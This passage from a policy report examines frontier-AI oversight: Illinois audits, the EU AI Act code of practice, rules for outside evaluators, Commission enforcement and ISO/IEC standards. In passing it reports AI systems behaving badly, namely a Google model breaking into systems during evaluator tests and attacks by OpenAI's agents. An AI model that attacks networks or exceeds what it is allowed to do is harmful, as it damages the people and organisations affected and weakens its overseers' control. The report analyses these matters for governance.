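According to Levi and colleagues, the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. Federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit, and Illinois legislators prepared for this by allowing the state to let developers follow a federal rule instead, if that rule requires equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. A developer that chose this route and broke the federal rule would also break Illinois law.

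The "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft by two members of Congress, comes close to a full regulatory market. The federal government would license and oversee IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire them for audits (DLA Piper, 2026). This would combine California's approval of examiners with Illinois's compulsory audit. Virginia has been more cautious, passing a law requiring state officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible.

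### What legislators copied

Karnofsky predicted that governments would copy the industry's frameworks, and the Illinois law supports that prediction. It requires developers to have a framework with the same main parts as a frontier safety policy and to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The copying was partly indirect, since the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the bill as modelled on the laws in California and New York.

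The origin of the audit requirement is less certain. It resembles the yearly outside review of whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares it with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of large online platforms. Legislators could have taken the idea from either. The plan for licensed private regulators predates the first frontier safety policy by more than three years, so California's IVOs did not grow out of those policies in the way Karnofsky described.

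He also expected government rules to become harder to evade than voluntary ones. In Illinois this is now true in one respect, because a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. xAI could decide for itself that its limit on lying did not cover a new model. If a developer put a similar limit in its Illinois framework, an auditor would examine a decision like that and a court could overrule it.

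However, a developer can avoid this by writing a vaguer framework. The act requires the developer to explain how it sets its thresholds but doesn't require numbers, and the developer can change the framework later if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Since vague promises are harder to enforce, the law may discourage the precise commitments that would make its audits useful.

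## The European code of practice and the official standards bodies

In Karnofsky's plan, companies adopt a standard and governments later copy it. The European Union started with a law, the AI Act, and left others to fill in the details, an order that O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe as common in the EU. In the United States, industry experts more often agree on good practices first, private bodies turn some of them into standards, and legislators may then cite those standards in law.

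The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide have models above it. The Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is acceptable.

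### How a developer can show that it complies

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. The experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter spent nine months on it, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

The European Commission promises signatories that it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code, which makes inspections more predictable and reduces paperwork. A company that does not sign must prove compliance another way. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

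A harmonised standard offers a company more than the code of practice does, because a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these standards at the Commission's request. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code carries the same presumption, but this is hard to reconcile with the code's own text. Developers can rely on the code until a harmonised standard for their models exists.

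| What the developer follows | Who writes it | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | Simpler, more predictable enforcement |
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | A legal presumption of compliance |
| International standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of national delegations | A certificate to show customers, but no presumption under the Act by itself |
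| Its own method | The developer | Flexibility, but it has to convince the Commission |

### What the code took from company policies

Although the law came first, much of the code's content came from the industry. The framework that signatories must write has the same structure as a frontier safety policy. It must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws on the code, on common elements of company policies and on California's law, so one document can largely serve all three.

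The code also allows signatories to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Companies have since weakened this commitment in their own policies. Anthropic, a signatory, removed a similar pledge from its policy in February 2026, so its commitment under the code is now stricter than its own policy. Each company still defines "acceptable" for itself, but it has to justify its definition and leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate the model.

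The code's minimum security standard requires companies to plan for attacks by insiders, including senior researchers, and by outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its own security standard in May 2025, so it may need stronger protections to comply with the code.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives each framework without redactions, whereas Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted audit report. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If 5% of a test's answers were scored wrongly, five samples would include one of them only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

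### When a new model needs an outside evaluator

The Decoder reported that the first draft of the code called for independent experts to test these models before release, and suggested using the AI Office and outside evaluators. In the final version, the developer finds the evaluators itself, and can do without them if the new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

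Suppose a signatory has already assessed and released Model A, and now wants to release Model B. It must compare the two models on each risk separately. On its biology tests, Model A scored 62% and Model B scores 61%. The signatory foresees no new way for Model B to contribute to a biological attack, and knows of no other difference that would increase the danger. Model B therefore counts as similarly safe on biology and needs no outside evaluator for that risk.

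On hacking tests, though, Model A scored 40% and Model B scored 55%. This is more than a minor increase, so the company has to look for an outside evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. If no qualified evaluator applies, the company may go ahead without one, but it must treat the missing evidence as an extra source of uncertainty when it judges the risk. It must also explain the omission to the AI Office.

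If the company finds an evaluator, it must provide enough time for the work. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A 20-day call for evaluators followed by 20 days of testing takes eight weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so a developer working at that pace would need to start looking well before the new model was finished. OpenAI, another signatory, gave SecureBio four business days to test Astra's knowledge of biology, a fifth of the time the code suggests, though this may not have been the only outside biology test.

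The evaluator also gets enough computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, it can see the model's written reasoning, its internal workings and relevant training data. The company may not store or analyse the evaluator's test questions and answers without permission.

The exemption for similarly safe models has weaknesses. The company runs the comparison itself, using quick benchmarks, so if it underestimates its model it may wrongly conclude that it needs no outside test. Small improvements can also add up. If each new model scores two points higher than the last, and the company treats each increase as too minor to matter, the score rises by ten points over five releases, possibly without any outside evaluation. The AI Office could object, since companies must interpret the code in light of its purpose. A model released before July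 2025 can also serve as the safe reference, even if no outsider ever tested it, as long as there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

### Independence, publication and bad findings

Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. A relevant PhD or three years' work in the field would count as evidence of expertise. They do not need a licence or accreditation.

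Evaluators must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The code sets no limit on how much of an evaluator's income may come from one client, so it is unclear whether a commercial supplier such as Irregular would qualify. METR's use of Anthropic's offices and laptops might count as operational dependence. The Commission has requested expert advice on evaluators' independence, which could lead to clearer rules. The code does not create a common fund to pay evaluators, so developers may still pay the ones they choose.

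Evaluators control the publication of their findings only within the limits of their confidentiality agreements, so a developer could use a broad agreement to keep an embarrassing result private. Researchers who examine a model after its release get better terms. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one. A company may not retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

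The company decides whether to release the model, even after a bad finding, and explains to the AI Office how the evaluator's work affected its decision. It must normally send this explanation by the release date, so the AI Office may have no time to study it beforehand.

Companies must also report serious incidents. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If this rule covered the break-ins by Google's model during Irregular's tests, Google would have had to tell the AI Office by that deadline, but it could still have waited months to tell the public.

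### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the first signatories. The safety chapter applies to no more than about 15 companies, so many of the 26 signatories were probably too small to be covered by it. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused to sign, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, adds that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

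The public may learn little from the code about companies that sign it, such as Mistral. Mistral had no full public safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026. If it has a model above the threshold, it should already have sent a framework to the AI Office. But the code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

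Companies that refuse to sign the code must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt a developer from the duties on systemic risk. These obligations partly address Karnofsky's worry that reckless companies would ignore a voluntary standard and overtake the others. However, a developer could avoid the rules by staying out of the European market.

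### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois.

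The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, but the Commission did not name them.

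Another set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety from more than 30 companies. Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that this number refers to the training data requests, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about outside evaluators. Receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

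On 11 September, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission can recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI.

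The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and it pays METR a small amount for technical advice. If the Office hires private firms for its own evaluations, those firms will have a customer that can demand access and does not profit from a favourable result.

### How an official standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Each country sends experts, who may come from companies, universities, public agencies or civil society. The experts revise a draft until nobody maintains a serious objection to an important part, and then the countries vote. A draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than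 a quarter of all votes are against.

Each country has one vote, but a multinational company can influence several votes by placing employees on several national committees. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people involved in AI standards. One said that large technology companies pay experts to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society representatives struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. OpenAI was largely absent, so even a committee dominated by large technology companies can lack expertise from an important frontier developer.

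CEN and CENELEC also work through national standards bodies. They can adopt international standards directly, but have found some inadequate for the AI Act and are writing their own. A company that follows an ISO standard may therefore still have more to do in Europe.

An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. METR estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every seven months, which would mean about a sixfold increase in 18 months and a 35-fold increase in 36. A test that was difficult when the committee started work could be too easy by the time it finished. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval, but these leave less time to notice when a company has written the rules to suit itself.

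### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Slow procedures are less of a problem for management standards, because good management changes more slowly than AI models. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its AI work. The company must assess risks, assign people to deal with them, check whether its procedures work and correct any failures. Anthropic is among the standard's early users.

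ISO/IEC 42006 requires the firms that issue these certificates to employ auditors who understand both AI and management systems, and to allow enough time for each audit. It builds on a general standard for certification firms, which restricts them from certifying a system they helped to design. This limits the kind of conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had at Enron, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

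A certificate is weak evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose two companies require a risk assessment and a director's approval before each release, and both follow this procedure. One releases a customer-service model. The other has a model that can take over a company network, and releases it after a director accepts the risk. Both could hold the same certificate, because the auditor checks how each company makes decisions, not what its model can do. The certificate is still useful, since a company that loses track of its own risk assessments is unlikely to manage a dangerous model well.

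### Who should write the newest standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards are the best realistic way to govern AI because the people who write them understand the technology, can update them faster than legislators can change a law, and can write one text for use in many countries. World Trade Organization rules support this international use by encouraging governments to base technical regulations on international standards. Mueller and Yoo concede that these standards are not binding, that industry can capture the process, and that the public has little say, but they answer that regulation has faults too and that it is unfair to compare standards with a perfect system.

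O'Keefe and colleagues' claim about speed is true of legislation, but experts drafted the European code in half the time the fastest ordinary ISO standard takes. They add that standards often cost hundreds of dollars each, which makes them harder for the public to read and criticise.

Standards committees also struggle with value judgments. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal to use in Britain. Countries could disagree just as strongly about how much risk of a catastrophe to accept, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to decide for them.

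Roberts and Ziosi propose that official bodies focus on well-established management procedures and leave the newest technical questions to specialists that can move faster, such as government institutes and the industry group MLCommons. For example, an ISO standard could require developers to test whether the strongest version of a model can help with biological weapons. A specialist body would maintain the test and replace it when it no longer suited newer models.

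This would suit a field that changes every few months, but the official committees appear to have weak links with the government institutes, and some of the specialists represent the companies that would have to take the tests. Roberts and Ziosi also based their argument on a study of fairness in language models. Experts may agree more easily on whether a model can break into a network than on whether it treats people fairly, so official bodies might do better with tests of dangerous capabilities than the study suggests.

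O'Keefe and colleagues suggest considering a new standards body for advanced AI safety, which would publish its standards for free and update them quickly. In the discussion under their proposal, a commenter who had written an earlier report on AI standards supports the idea but says that standards rarely change what leading companies do, though they are good at spreading those companies' practices to everyone else. This matters in frontier AI because the leading companies build the most dangerous models.
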